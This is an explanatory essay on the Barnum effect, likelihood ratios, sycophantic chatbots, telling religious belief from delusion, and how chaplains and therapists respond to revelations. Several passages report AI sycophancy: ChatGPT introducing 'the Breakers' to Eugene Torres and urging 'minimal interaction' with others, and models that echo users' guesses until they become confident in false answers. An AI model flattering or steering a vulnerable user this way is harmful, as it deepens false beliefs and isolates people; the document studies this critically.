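A prediction or description can seem uncannily accurate because it fits nearly everybody. Psychologists use the term "Barnum effect" for people's tendency to accept such statements as specific to them. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, demonstrated it on his own psychology class. He gave 39 students a personality test, and a week later handed each of them a typed sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical, with 13 statements that Forer had taken largely from a news-stand astrology book.

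On a scale from zero to five, the students gave the sketch an average of about 4.3 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. They accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements. One student accepted only five and rated the sketch 2, but still gave a 4 to the test that had supposedly produced it. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing. *The Barnum Effect*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Western Ontario, reports that the average was 4.2 when researchers repeated the experiment in the 1970s and 1980s.

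Of the 39 students, 38 accepted the statement that they sometimes seriously doubted whether they had decided or acted rightly. Even a perfect judge of character could therefore get a likelihood ratio of only 39/38, or about 1.03, from this statement. The students were right that the statement was true of them, but they failed to consider whether it was also true of their classmates.

ChatGPT's early message to Eugene Torres, that many people sense something "off, scripted or staged" about reality, was close to a statement of this kind. The prediction that "someone important to your path will appear this month" is similar, because most people will meet someone that month who could fit the description. If a prediction that a stranger called Agnes will phone on Thursday came true, it would be much better evidence, provided the person had written it down beforehand and hadn't made many others.

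### When the assistant agrees

The same test applies to an assistant's agreement. Suppose it would agree with a user's claim 95% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so its agreement raises the probability of a one-in-a-million claim to about 1.06 in a million. Its disagreement would be stronger evidence, halving the odds, because it disagrees 5% of the time when the claim is true and 10% when it is false.

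An assistant's answers can be this uninformative even when its honest answers would help distinguish true claims from false ones. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) treats each answer as either an honest report or an echo of the user's stated view. Suppose an assistant's honest answers agree with true claims 75% of the time and with false ones 50% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. If four in five answers are echoes of users who believe the claims, the overall rates become 95% and 90%, a ratio of about 1.06, so the assistant's agreement is much weaker evidence that a claim is true.

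An assistant can't learn from its training or the conversation whether a user was chosen for a secret mission, so it should be equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, which means its agreement isn't evidence for the claim. Asking again doesn't help, because the assistant's earlier answers are part of the input for each new one. A user could instead test how readily it agrees with false claims by having a friend enter the same story as their own. If the assistant tells both people that they are the only one chosen, at least one of those answers is false.

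A chatbot's response to a claim can also depend on the context in which it appears. Luthra (2026) found in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* that models correctly criticised claims presented on their own that they had affirmed mid-conversation. The samples were small and most of the tests used a single model, but a user who wants a useful answer would do well to present the claim in a new chat, as somebody else's, without the earlier agreement.

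### How flattery misleads a perfect reasoner

A user who knew all this might still go wrong. The imaginary user in the model by Chandra and colleagues starts out undecided about a fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. Her arithmetic is always correct, but she is misled because she uses the wrong likelihood ratio.

In each round, the chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a three in five chance of pointing towards the truth. The user knows this probability and assumes that the chatbot picks one piece at random and reports it honestly, so she multiplies her odds by 1.5 in whichever direction it points. But a chatbot that always flatters, and is free to invent evidence, will support whatever she has just said whether or not it is true, so the correct multiplier is 1, which leaves her odds unchanged.

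One such message takes her from 50% to 60%. In the model, her chance of voicing an opinion matches her confidence in it, so she is now more likely to repeat this one and have the chatbot support it again. In this way, an opinion she may first have voiced almost at random can grow into near-certainty, even though the chatbot only supports her latest opinion and isn't trying to persuade her of anything.

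Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled the user too, but less often than the flattering chatbot did at every rate of invention they tried. False evidence therefore does more harm when it matches the user's opinion.

The first of two remedies they tried was to forbid the chatbot to say anything false. If vaccines are safe and she says they are dangerous, an impartial chatbot will report evidence on her side 40% of the time. A flattering chatbot that must tell the truth can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports her, which is 64% of the time. If vaccines really were dangerous, the figure would be 84%, so a message supporting her is still some evidence, being about 1.3 times as likely if she is right. But she treats it as 1.5 times as likely, and the errors add up.

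The second remedy was to warn her that the chatbot might flatter her, so that she estimated how often it did so as well as what was true. This helped a great deal, but when flattery affected between 10% and 50% of replies, she still became almost certain of the false answer more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the risk fell because constant agreement made the flattery easier to detect. When the team combined the remedies, the flattering chatbot that stuck to true facts misled the warned user more often than the one that made things up, probably because carefully chosen facts made the flattery harder to detect.

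The team chose the numbers arbitrarily but reports that the general pattern doesn't depend much on them. The model also includes only one of the user's beliefs, leaving out her friends, her lack of sleep and the rest of her life. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a later model that adds the user's love of flattery and describes a mind that can switch between two stable interpretations, one of them delusional. Both are models of how people might be misled rather than observations of people.

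Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar idea on 557 volunteers in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Each saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them, and then received further examples from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Many people first guess that the numbers go up by two, and a chatbot can match this guess by offering 8, 10, 12. That example fits the rule, but the chatbot picked it because of the guess. It would be good evidence for the guess if somebody had drawn it at random from all the sequences that fit the rule, since random even numbers seldom go up by exactly two.

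With the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, 5.9% of the volunteers found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. With random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The ordinary chatbot's results were statistically equivalent to those of a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. The puzzle took about five minutes and little was at stake, so we can't infer from it how people would respond when the subject is their own destiny. But it does show that a chatbot can make people more confident in a wrong answer without telling them anything false.

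The Chandra model can't explain how someone first comes to take an idea seriously, which matters especially for personal revelations. A user who started out seeing a one-in-a-million chance that she had been chosen would almost always say that she had not been, and the flattering chatbot would agree with her. In the published excerpts of Torres's conversation, it was ChatGPT that introduced the Breakers.

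*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the user was the main driver. Over time, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence on its later ones. The conversations were a selected group, and the analysis doesn't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. But it suggests that a chatbot's agreement may reflect its own earlier text as much as the user's opinion, and neither is independent evidence that the user's belief is true.

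### When a believer starts from different odds

A religious user could object that this reasoning assumes a sceptic's numbers. Johansen and Osman, in *Coincidences: A Fundamental Consequence of Rational Cognition*, contrast a "believer view", in which coincidences are evidence of hidden or paranormal causes, with a "skeptic view", in which people misread chance. Someone who already thinks that God guides events will not start at one in a million. If their religion teaches that God has a task for everyone, they may be nearly certain that he has one for them, whatever they see on a clock, but the one-in-a-million figure was for a mission that sets a person apart.

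Even for that kind of mission, two people can reasonably start from different odds. Suppose a believer starts at one in a hundred, a sceptic starts at one in a million, and they agree on ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The believer ends at about 91% and the sceptic at about 0.1%. Neither has made a mistake, and the calculation can't be used to determine whose starting point was better.

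They may also disagree about the ratio, because it depends on what God would do. If God could equally well have used any of a thousand signs, the chance of this one was only one in a thousand, even for someone he had chosen. The believer might say that God would certainly have sent this one, but that singles out the sign after it has appeared.

The believer and the sceptic can settle some of their disagreements. They can work out how often chance would produce the sign, and check whether the believer named it in advance and counted the weeks when it didn't appear. They can also find out whether the assistant gives other people the same answer. If they conclude that the ratio is close to 1, seeing 11:11 is almost no evidence that the believer was chosen, so the believer stays at about one in a hundred and the sceptic at about one in a million. The believer may still have other reasons for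 thinking they were chosen.

Calculating how often coincidences happen by chance can't establish David Myers's claim in *The Power of Coincidence* that they "tell us nothing of spiritual significance". A person who believes that God is present in everything may take seeing 11:11 as a reminder to pray without treating it as evidence of anything, and an assistant has no reason to argue with that. If the same person asks whether the number proves that they were chosen, the assistant can ask how often they would expect to see 11:11 if they hadn't been, and help them work out the answer.

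## Telling an unusual belief from a delusion

Someone who takes seeing 11:11 as proof that they were chosen may have misjudged how often it would happen by chance, as many healthy people do, or they may be ill. The probability of seeing it is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Much of the psychiatric research suggests that what a person believes matters less to the distinction than how they hold the belief and what happens to the rest of their life.

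### The psychiatric definition

Many clinicians make diagnoses with the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). The current edition, the DSM-5-TR, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025, *I was trying to save the world*). In one common type, the grandiose delusion, people think they have special powers or stand apart from everyone else. The belief "I was placed here to wake the others" would be a grandiose delusion if it also met the DSM's definition.

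The DSM also requires that a delusion be a belief "not ordinarily accepted by other members of the person's culture or subculture", and gives an article of religious faith as an example of a belief this excludes. A Catholic who believes that the bread at Mass becomes the body of Christ is therefore not deluded, however certain she is.

Hopkins Guides' *Delusions*, a clinical reference work, adds that clinicians should think carefully before using the word "delusion" for beliefs, including religious ones, whose truth nobody can know with reasonable certainty. Most speculative metaphysical beliefs are of this kind. Hardly any evidence could conflict with the claim that we live in a simulation, so a person who keeps believing it isn't ignoring contrary evidence.

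People can also need help with their faith without having a mental disorder. The DSM has a separate category, "religious or spiritual problem", which clinicians can use when such a problem is their focus. *Magnetic resonance imaging signatures of neuroinflammation in major depressive disorder* quotes the DSM's examples, which include distress over losing or questioning one's faith and difficulties after converting to a new one. In that study, 37 patients with depression met the definition, but so did 43 people in the comparison group.

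In September 2025, the American Psychiatric Association widened the category to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The Human Flourishing Program (2025), a Harvard research group that worked on the change, wanted clinicians to recognise moral struggles without treating them as illnesses. *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* (Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues, 2025) includes moral dilemmas and moral injury in the category. Moral injury is the lasting harm of acting against one's conscience or seeing others do so. A user who can't sleep because she thinks she is disobeying God might belong in this category, but she could also have a disorder.

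### When ordinary events feel significant

A person has an idea of reference when an ordinary event seems to be about them. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* (2026) quotes a questionnaire item that asks people whether something in a magazine or on television has ever seemed meant for them personally. Many people have felt this about a song on the radio. A person with a delusion of reference is convinced that the event is about them.

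In 2003, the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed an explanation of how delusions form. The brain chemical dopamine helps to regulate salience, the process by which some things grab our attention and drive our thoughts and behaviour. In Kapur's theory, an overactive dopamine system makes neutral events feel important, which he called aberrant salience. The person then tries to make sense of this feeling, and the delusion is the explanation they arrive at.

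*Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* illustrates the theory with a newspaper left open at a story about email hacking. A person with mild tendencies of this kind might wonder whether it is a sign. A person with active psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, may be certain it is a warning that somebody is reading their email. The change can be gradual. *Aberrant salience relationship with first rank symptoms* describes an early stage in which meaningful coincidences multiply until every event seems to point to a new reality.

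If Kapur is right, the feeling of significance comes first and the belief second. Working out how often 11:11 turns up by chance might then weaken the belief but leave the feeling, and the person would still want an explanation for it. A chatbot can supply one in seconds. Torres had told ChatGPT only that he sensed something wrong with the world, and it responded by telling him about the Breakers. Nobody has shown that his dopamine system played a part in that feeling.

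*On Biology, Phenomenology, and Pharmacology in Schizophrenia*, a letter replying to Kapur, objects that up to 30% of patients with schizophrenia get little benefit from drugs that strongly block dopamine, and that clozapine, the most effective drug, blocks the main dopamine receptor only modestly. Excess dopamine therefore can't fully explain the disorder.

The feeling also occurs outside psychosis. Solomonova and colleagues quote Düdjom Lingpa, a nineteenth-century Tibetan Buddhist, who listed passing experiences that concentration practice can bring on. In one, the meditator thinks "that must be a sign or omen for me" and speculates compulsively about birdsong and everything they see and feel.

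### Why content does not decide

A delusion can be true. *When Delusion Becomes Reality* (2026) describes a patient who was certain for six years that their spouse was unfaithful, and who treated expenses and small changes in routine as clues. Parts of the belief later proved correct. According to the case report, the way the patient had reached the belief and held on to it still supported a diagnosis of delusion, although the belief's truth made the diagnosis much harder.

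*A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (2026) notes that delusions tend to concern trust, ability, love, religion and death, and that mentally healthy people have similar ideas about all of these. Solomonova and colleagues cite estimates that 10% to 30% of people outside clinical settings have some delusional ideas.

Poor use of evidence doesn't cleanly separate the two groups either. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* notes that many delusions follow very strange experiences, which are a kind of evidence. A man who hears a voice when nobody is there has more to explain than someone who picked up a false belief from a website.

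Knowing how religious someone is also doesn't help much. *The Role of Spirituality and Religiosity* (2025) summarises a study of 133 inpatients in Ohio in which people who had been more religiously active before admission had somewhat stronger religious delusions. The correlation was 0.27, so religious activity accounted for about 7% of the variation. In *Delusional disorders with religious content*, Borisova, Kopeyko and colleagues (2021) found religious delusions more often among non-believers in a state clinic.

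### Hare Krishnas, Druids and patients

Peters, Day and colleagues (1999), in *Delusional ideation in religious and psychotic populations*, tested these distinctions on people with unusual beliefs who were living ordinary lives. They compared members of two new religious movements, Hare Krishnas and Druids, with Christians, non-religious people, and psychotic inpatients who had delusions. Everyone completed two measures of delusions, including the Peters Delusions Inventory, on which people report beliefs that resemble clinical delusions and rate how distressing each one is, how much they think about it and how sure they are of it.

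| Measure | Hare Krishnas and Druids against Christians and non-religious people | Hare Krishnas and Druids against patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of delusion-like beliefs | Higher | No significant difference |
| Conviction | Higher | No significant difference |
| Preoccupation | Higher | Lower |
| Distress | Not significantly higher | Lower |

The patients also had more florid symptoms. The Christians and the non-religious people did not differ on any measure, so being religious did not by itself raise the scores.

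A psychiatrist who saw only the beliefs and the ratings of certainty would have had trouble telling the Hare Krishnas and Druids from the patients. As Emmanuelle Peters has put it, "It is not what you believe but how you believe it" (quoted in *The neurobiology of schizotypy*). But the study of these groups compared averages at one time, so it can't show whether a particular Druid is well. Members who became ill may also have left their groups before anyone could recruit them.

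*Clinical profiles of Hare Krishna devotees* partly addresses the worry about recruitment by testing all 42 members of the temple in Melbourne. Their scores on three questionnaires were within the normal range, as were the findings from a psychiatric interview with six members picked at random. Here too, the sample did not include anyone who had already left the temple.

Later research complicates the result for conviction. *Dimensions of Delusions and Attribution Biases along the Continuum of Psychosis* (2015) used the same inventory with 70 patients in a first episode of psychosis and 642 people at low risk. The patients averaged 3.01 for conviction and the low-risk group 0.79. The gap in distress was almost as large, at 2.94 against 0.91. Twelve people who had frequent psychotic-like experiences but were not patients scored between the two groups on both measures.

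Both results can be right. Most people in a general sample are not very sure of their odd ideas, so strong conviction stands out. In a religious movement, members may be just as sure as patients because the beliefs are their religion. An assistant that treated certainty as a symptom would therefore make most of its mistakes with devout people.

A lack of distress is less reassuring when someone believes they have a glorious mission than when they fear being watched, because the mission may make them feel better than they have in years. *Psychological characteristics of religious delusions* compared religious delusions with other kinds among 383 patients and found that the religious ones were much more often accompanied by grandiosity (odds ratio 7.5). The patients with religious delusions were also somewhat more willing than the others to consider alternatives, so an occasional "I could be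 wrong" doesn't rule out a delusion.

Researchers therefore also ask whether the person can still work, look after themselves and get on with others. The 2026 study that quotes the magazine question used a second scale, on which patients describe their main delusion in a sentence and then answer six questions about preoccupation, distress, conviction and disruption to their lives.

Solomonova and colleagues found a similar approach among Buddhists in the West. They drew on interviews with 68 meditators who had run into difficulties and 33 teachers and clinicians. Buddhist communities treated some delusion-like ideas as a normal part of practice, and how people responded depended partly on how long an idea lasted, how severe it was and how it affected the meditator. Some of the teachers and clinicians still regarded such ideas as a "red flag" that called for close monitoring, if not immediate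 intervention.

### Does it matter how many people believe it?

Psychiatrists and philosophers disagree about whether the exception for shared beliefs is justified in principle. In *Couldn't Delusion be a Cultural Phenomenon?*, Zupin, Celoria and Rapisarda (2021) see a contradiction between this exception and psychiatry's own study of shared delusions. European psychiatrists were already describing *folie à plusieurs*, a delusion that several people share, in the nineteenth century, and cultural psychiatrists have long studied mass delusions. If a group can share a delusion, then the fact that other people hold a belief can't be what makes it healthy.

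In The Conversation's *Is belief in God a delusion?*, the researchers Ryan McKay and Robert Ross describe an Australian man who believed that somebody had stolen his penis and replaced it with another. He cut it and poured boiling water on it, and was surprised that this hurt. In Australia this is plainly a delusion, but in some other countries whole communities have panicked about genital theft. The definition of delusion seems to imply that the same belief stops being a delusion once enough people around the believer share it, and that the founder of a religion may be deluded until other people join it.

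McKay and Ross defend the exception anyway, because a definition that classed most people as ill would be useless in a clinic. They describe a young Bengali woman in Australia who believed that a jinn, an invisible spirit, had possessed her husband. Her psychiatrists got advice from a Muslim Bengali caseworker who knew what people in her community ordinarily believe. McKay and Ross also point out that shared beliefs tend to bind people together, while delusions tend to isolate them. In *Derationalizing Delusions*, Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson likewise argue against explaining delusions by faulty reasoning alone. Bell's other work stresses changes in how people relate to one another.

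The exception makes most sense as a rule about evidence. People learn most of what they believe from parents, teachers and neighbours, so if everyone in a village believes in jinn, we don't need illness to explain why one villager does. That doesn't settle whether jinn exist. Shared beliefs can also be harmful, and McKay and Ross think harmful beliefs are far more dangerous when many people hold them. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (2025) reviews intermediate categories for such cases, including the "overvalued idea", which fits a person's background and is supported by a community but can still take over their life.

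A woman might work out her own theology from books and know nobody who agrees with her. Read literally, the culture clause does not exempt her belief. If the clause is about evidence, she lacks one reassuring explanation of where her belief came from, but holding a belief that nobody else shares is not a symptom. The definition still requires the belief to be fixed, and a clinician would still want to know whether it frightens her and whether she is managing her life. It would also help to know whether she can do reality testing, which means checking an interpretation against other explanations and against evidence from outside the conversation.

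Personal revelations often fall outside the exception even when the believer belongs to a large religion. Many Christians expect Christ to return, but very few congregations would accept a member's claim to be Christ. A member's claim that God has called him to change jobs is different, because churchgoers often say such things to one another. A chatbot's agreement can't substitute for a community's, because a chatbot doesn't share the user's daily life and wouldn't notice if he stopped eating.

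### What an assistant can tell from text

A clinician can see that a patient hasn't washed, hear how fast they are talking and call a relative. An assistant usually has only what the user types, which might be a sincere account, a joke or part of a novel.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and about 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Mania is a state of extreme energy and elation or irritability, often with little sleep. The company wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside experts review its definitions, and estimated how common the signs were in real conversations.

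A rate of 0.07% is 700 people per million weekly users, but it doesn't measure how many people are ill. OpenAI says its initial analysis may change significantly, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. The figure could also be too low, because someone with a delusion may describe it calmly or use ChatGPT only for unrelated tasks such as finding recipes.

When a condition is rare, even a very good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.07% of users are in such an emergency, and that a detector catches 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both detector percentages are generous. Among a million users, the detector flags 665 of the 700 who are in an emergency, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,300, or 9,993 people. Only 665 of its 10,658 alarms are right, or about 6%.

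An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95, far higher than that of a sighting of 11:11 in the earlier discussion of signs and coincidences. But the odds before the alarm are about 1 to 1,400, so the alarm raises them to only about 1 to 15. With a specificity of 99.9%, about 40% of the alarms would be right. If the detector judged single messages instead of users, still with a likelihood ratio of 95, and one message in 10,000 came from a real emergency, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be right.

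A detector can be more accurate when it is used mainly on people who are more likely to be ill, but the healthy people in such a group are also harder to distinguish from the ill ones. Suppose that 2% of users who say they have received a mission are in an emergency. If specificity stayed at 99%, about two thirds of the alarms would be correct. But healthy people with a strong sense of mission write many of the same things as patients, as the scores of the Hare Krishnas and Druids suggest. If specificity fell to 80%, only about 9% of the alarms would be correct.

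OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of whether a model gives unacceptable answers when there are signs that a user may have isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. A model that treated every believer as mentally ill could do well on this test, so it can't show how often models mistake an unusual belief for a delusion.

Both kinds of mistake can do serious harm. Borisova and colleagues found destructive behaviour in 33 of 70 inpatients (47.1%) who had schizophrenia and religious delusions. These patients were ill enough to be in hospital, so the percentage doesn't apply to people who talk to a chatbot about God, but it shows the harm that can follow when nobody notices a delusion in time. The imaginary detector would also miss 35 people in every million users.

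If an assistant wrongly treats a believer as ill, the believer may feel insulted and stop confiding in it, or move to a chatbot that agrees with everything. Someone who is ill may also lose a source of support if the assistant treats their religion as the problem. Solomonova and colleagues cite a review in which 27 studies identified religion as a risk factor for delusions and hallucinations, and 20 identified it as protective, for instance because it gave people meaning and ways of coping.

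The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does next. Asking how the user has been sleeping does little harm to the 15 healthy people for each one in danger, but telling all 16 that they are psychotic, or refusing to go on talking about religion, does a lot. Even clinicians sometimes disagree about the right response. When OpenAI asked them to judge model answers to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

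### Changes that justify concern

An assistant doesn't have to decide whether God speaks to people, or whether the world is a simulation, to notice that somebody is in trouble. These changes justify concern whatever the person believes:

- They are sleeping very little for several nights, especially if they don't feel tired.
- They have stopped a prescribed medicine or changed the dose because of the belief, or are taking more of a drug in order to see further.
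- They are cutting off family and friends, or have come to think that everyone who doubts the message is part of a plot.
- They can't think about anything else, and have stopped eating properly, working or looking after their children.
- They talk about hurting themselves or somebody else, or plan to prove the belief by doing something that would be dangerous if it were false.
- They have a mission that requires drastic action now, before they have had time to sleep on it or ask anybody.
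- They are terrified, or feel that something outside them is controlling their thoughts.

Danger to life needs urgent help from other people, even if there are no other signs. Most of the other signs have to be judged in context, because religious people also keep vigils, fast and go on silent retreats. A monk who gets up at 3 a.m. to pray is following a routine that others know about and have practised for years, unlike an accountant who has slept two hours a night since Tuesday because the messages come after midnight. The assistant can ask what has changed and who else knows, but a chaplain or doctor can find out much more in person.

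Torres showed several of these signs within a few weeks, but anyone who saw only his requests for help with office tasks would have thought he was fine.

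## How chaplains and pastoral counsellors respond

Hospital chaplains regularly meet people who think that God has just spoken to them, often before anyone knows whether they are ill. A chaplain may see a Catholic, a Hindu and an atheist in one afternoon, so she can't judge what they tell her by one religion's tests, as a bishop would, and she has no authority to diagnose them. Chaplains and counsellors have developed ways of taking such people seriously without telling them what their experience was.

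### Care for people of any faith or none

A chaplain works in an institution such as a hospital or a prison and looks after whoever is there. Under the *Code of Conduct for Healthcare Chaplains* (2024) from the UK Board of Healthcare Chaplaincy, which keeps a register of hospital chaplains, they serve everyone who wants their care, "whether they adhere to a particular faith, belief system, philosophy or not". A parish priest or an imam, by contrast, mostly serves people who share his religion. He teaches its doctrine, leads its worship and can tell a member what the community accepts.

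UKBHC distinguishes spiritual care from religious care. Spiritual care usually happens one to one and makes no assumptions about what the person believes. Religious care takes place within a shared faith and includes its rites. A chaplain who is a Catholic priest can give a Catholic patient both. He can listen to a Muslim patient and keep her company, and ask a local imam to come if she wants prayers. Spiritual care for an atheist who sees no point in another round of chemotherapy might be a conversation about her garden and her grandchildren.

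Chaplains usually have beliefs of their own. The Association of Professional Chaplains' *Code of Ethics* (2000), an American code, requires members to stay in good standing with the faith community that ordained or endorsed them. The Humanist Society's *Chaplain Code of Conduct* requires humanist chaplains to support religious people's practices with as much care as they would give humanists, and forbids them from encouraging believers to become humanists.

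*Sunrise Review Spiritual Care Providers* (2024), from Utah's licensing reviewers at OPLR, adds that a clinical chaplain's role does not include imposing theological interpretations on others. A chaplain who tells a patient what her vision meant is giving a theological interpretation, even if they belong to the same church, so the limit covers more than attempts at conversion.

### What the professional rules require

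Counsellors, unlike chaplains, provide therapy, and pastoral counsellors also have religious training. *Competencies for Addressing Spiritual and Religious Issues in Counseling* lists 14 skills that a counsellor should have when a client brings up religion. ASERVIC, an American association concerned with spiritual, ethical and religious values in counselling, last revised the list in 2009.

| | Association of Professional Chaplains | UKBHC | ASERVIC |
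|---|---|---|---|
| Imposing beliefs | "refrain from imposing doctrinal positions or spiritual practices" | Names "proselytising" as inappropriate behaviour | The counsellor "continuously evaluates the influence" of their own beliefs on the client |
| The person's own tradition | "affirm the religious and spiritual freedom of all persons" | Rites and other help must be "in line with their faith and belief, customs and philosophy" | Use concepts "consistent with the client's spiritual and/or religious perspectives" |
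| Limits of competence | "accurately represent their professional qualifications and affiliations" | "Be aware of the limits of your professional competence" | Identify the limits of one's understanding of the client's perspective |
| Referral | "make referrals or obtain consultations when in the best interests of those served" | "Make a timely referral" when a need goes beyond one's role, experience or safe practice | Know religious leaders to consult and to refer clients to |

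The American chaplains' code dates from September 2000, and the association still links to it from its *Professional Ethics* page. The British code replaced an earlier version in September 2024. The ASERVIC list supplements the American Counseling Association's general code. That association planned to publish a new edition of the general code, the *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), in autumn 2026.

Under these rules, a chaplain may be open about her beliefs but may not press them on people, partly because those people are in a weak position. The Council on Collaboration's *Common Code of Ethics for Chaplains, Pastoral Counselors, Pastoral Educators and Students* (2004), which six North American organisations adopted, reminds members of the imbalance of power between them and their clients. If a chaplain tells a patient "God must have a plan for you", it can sound like an authoritative judgement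 rather than the pleasantry it would be from another patient.

The rules also don't require chaplains to confirm what people believe. When American chaplains promise to "affirm" religious freedom, they are supporting a person's right to believe something, not presenting the belief as true. The Association of Professional Chaplains' *Guidelines For The Chaplain's Role In Health Care Ethics* tell chaplains to recognise the importance of personal beliefs, and a belief can be important to someone whether or not it is true.

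The ASERVIC rule about using the client's own concepts is easy to misapply. If a client says the devil is attacking her, a counsellor could ask, "What do people in your church do when they feel under attack?" This uses her language and leaves open what is happening to her. Asking "Where will the devil strike next?" would accept her explanation and invite her to add to it.

### Taking a spiritual history

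Doctors, nurses and chaplains often begin with a spiritual history, a short set of questions about what a person believes and how it affects their life. The American physician Christina Puchalski developed a widely used one called FICA. The F is for faith or belief, and the questioner asks whether the person considers themselves religious or spiritual and, if not, what gives their life meaning. The I is for importance, which covers how much this matters to them and whether it influences how they look after themselves. The C is for community, and the A is for address, or how they would like staff to address these matters in their care.

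HOPE, which the physicians Gowri Anandarajah and Ellen Hight published in 2001, starts with sources of hope, comfort and strength before moving to organised religion, personal practices, and how all of these affect medical decisions. A patient who would answer "no" to a question about faith may still have plenty to say about what gives him strength.

The answers to both sets of questions make it easier to understand an unusual experience later, though neither set is about whether the beliefs are true. Hearing from God may be nothing new for a woman who has prayed in tongues every Sunday for 20 years. But if a man had no interest in religion until last week, the chaplain will want to know what has changed.

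She then asks an open question about the experience, such as "What was that like?" or "What has it meant to you since?" A question like "Was it an angel?" would supply an answer, as ChatGPT's question about glitches did for Eugene Torres. After the person replies, she reflects the feeling back without naming a cause. If he says a presence entered the room and he stopped being afraid, she might say, "You felt that somebody was with you, and the fear went." If she said "When the presence came, it took away your fear," she would be treating the presence as a fact. The two replies are so similar that a tired chaplain can easily use the wrong one.

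The chaplain also asks who else knows about the experience. With the person's agreement, she may contact their priest or a relative to find out whether the person has always talked this way. ECFMG's *Health Care Team (HCT)* includes contacting local clergy, at the patient's request, in the chaplain's job. The person's religious community may itself be harming them, and UKBHC expects chaplains to recognise spiritual abuse, a pattern of coercive control in a religious setting that can include demands for obedience and isolation from other people. If a chaplain told a patient to have "minimal interaction" with people, as ChatGPT told Torres, her colleagues would have reason to worry about her conduct.

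### Neither confronting nor colluding

UKBHC says chaplains do not offer "therapy". If a patient may have a delusion, the chaplain brings in clinicians. Mental health staff commonly learn neither to confront a delusion nor to collude with it. Confronting means telling the patient that the belief is false and arguing about it. Colluding means agreeing with the belief or acting as though it were true, and an assistant that affirms a claim does the same.

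Many psychiatrists once avoided discussing delusions with patients. Freeman (2024), in *Understanding and Treating Persecutory Delusions*, recalls that in the 1990s the prevailing view was that talking to patients about their fears achieved nothing and could make them worse. According to *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect*, this view came from the idea that delusions differ in kind from ordinary beliefs and so can't be changed by reasoning. Later surveys found a continuum between normal and psychotic experiences, and therapists adapted cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), originally a treatment for depression, to treat delusions directly.

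Suppose that a woman believes her neighbours are signalling to her with their bathroom light. Following the principles in *Cognitive behavioural therapy versus supportive therapy for persistent positive symptoms*, a trial protocol, her therapy might go like this:

1. She and the therapist agree on a problem. She may not accept that she is ill, but she does agree that she is exhausted.
2. The therapist explains that many people have suspicions like hers, especially when they are short of sleep, so that she feels less ashamed of them.
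3. They trace what happened one night. The light came on, she took it for a signal, she was frightened, and she sat up until four watching the window.
4. The therapist asks how she came to the belief: "What makes you believe this is so?"
5. They look for other explanations, preferably her own, and for a way to check them. She wonders about a timer switch, and her sister offers to ask the neighbours.

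The last two steps depend on the earlier ones. Zangrilli and colleagues, in *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, analysed recordings of 14 first meetings with newly admitted patients. In at least 12 of them, the psychiatrist challenged the belief or suggested another explanation. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* gives "Could it have been a coincidence?" as an example of this approach, and notes that it often made the patients defensive. The question is reasonable, but a patient who has just met the doctor may think the doctor is politely telling him he is wrong.

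### How much the therapy helps

*Cognitive behavioural therapy for the treatment of schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Berendsen, Berendse and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 earlier meta-analyses and recalculated the results of the 16 that gave enough data. Across 27 trials, it found that CBT had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations on delusions at the end of treatment (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.51). This means, roughly, that a randomly chosen patient who had received CBT would have milder delusions than one from a comparison group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if CBT had no effect.

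This is a modest benefit, and it may not last. Berendsen and colleagues graded the evidence on delusions as "suggestive", the third of five levels, and at longer follow-up the evidence for CBT became weak or non-significant. The trials' results also varied more than chance would explain. It is also hard to predict which patients will do well. In *Treatment effect modifiers of cognitive behaviour therapy in people with psychosis*, Varese, Sudell and colleagues (2025) found no features of patients or therapy that reliably changed CBT's effect on overall symptoms, though they obtained only about half of the data they had requested.

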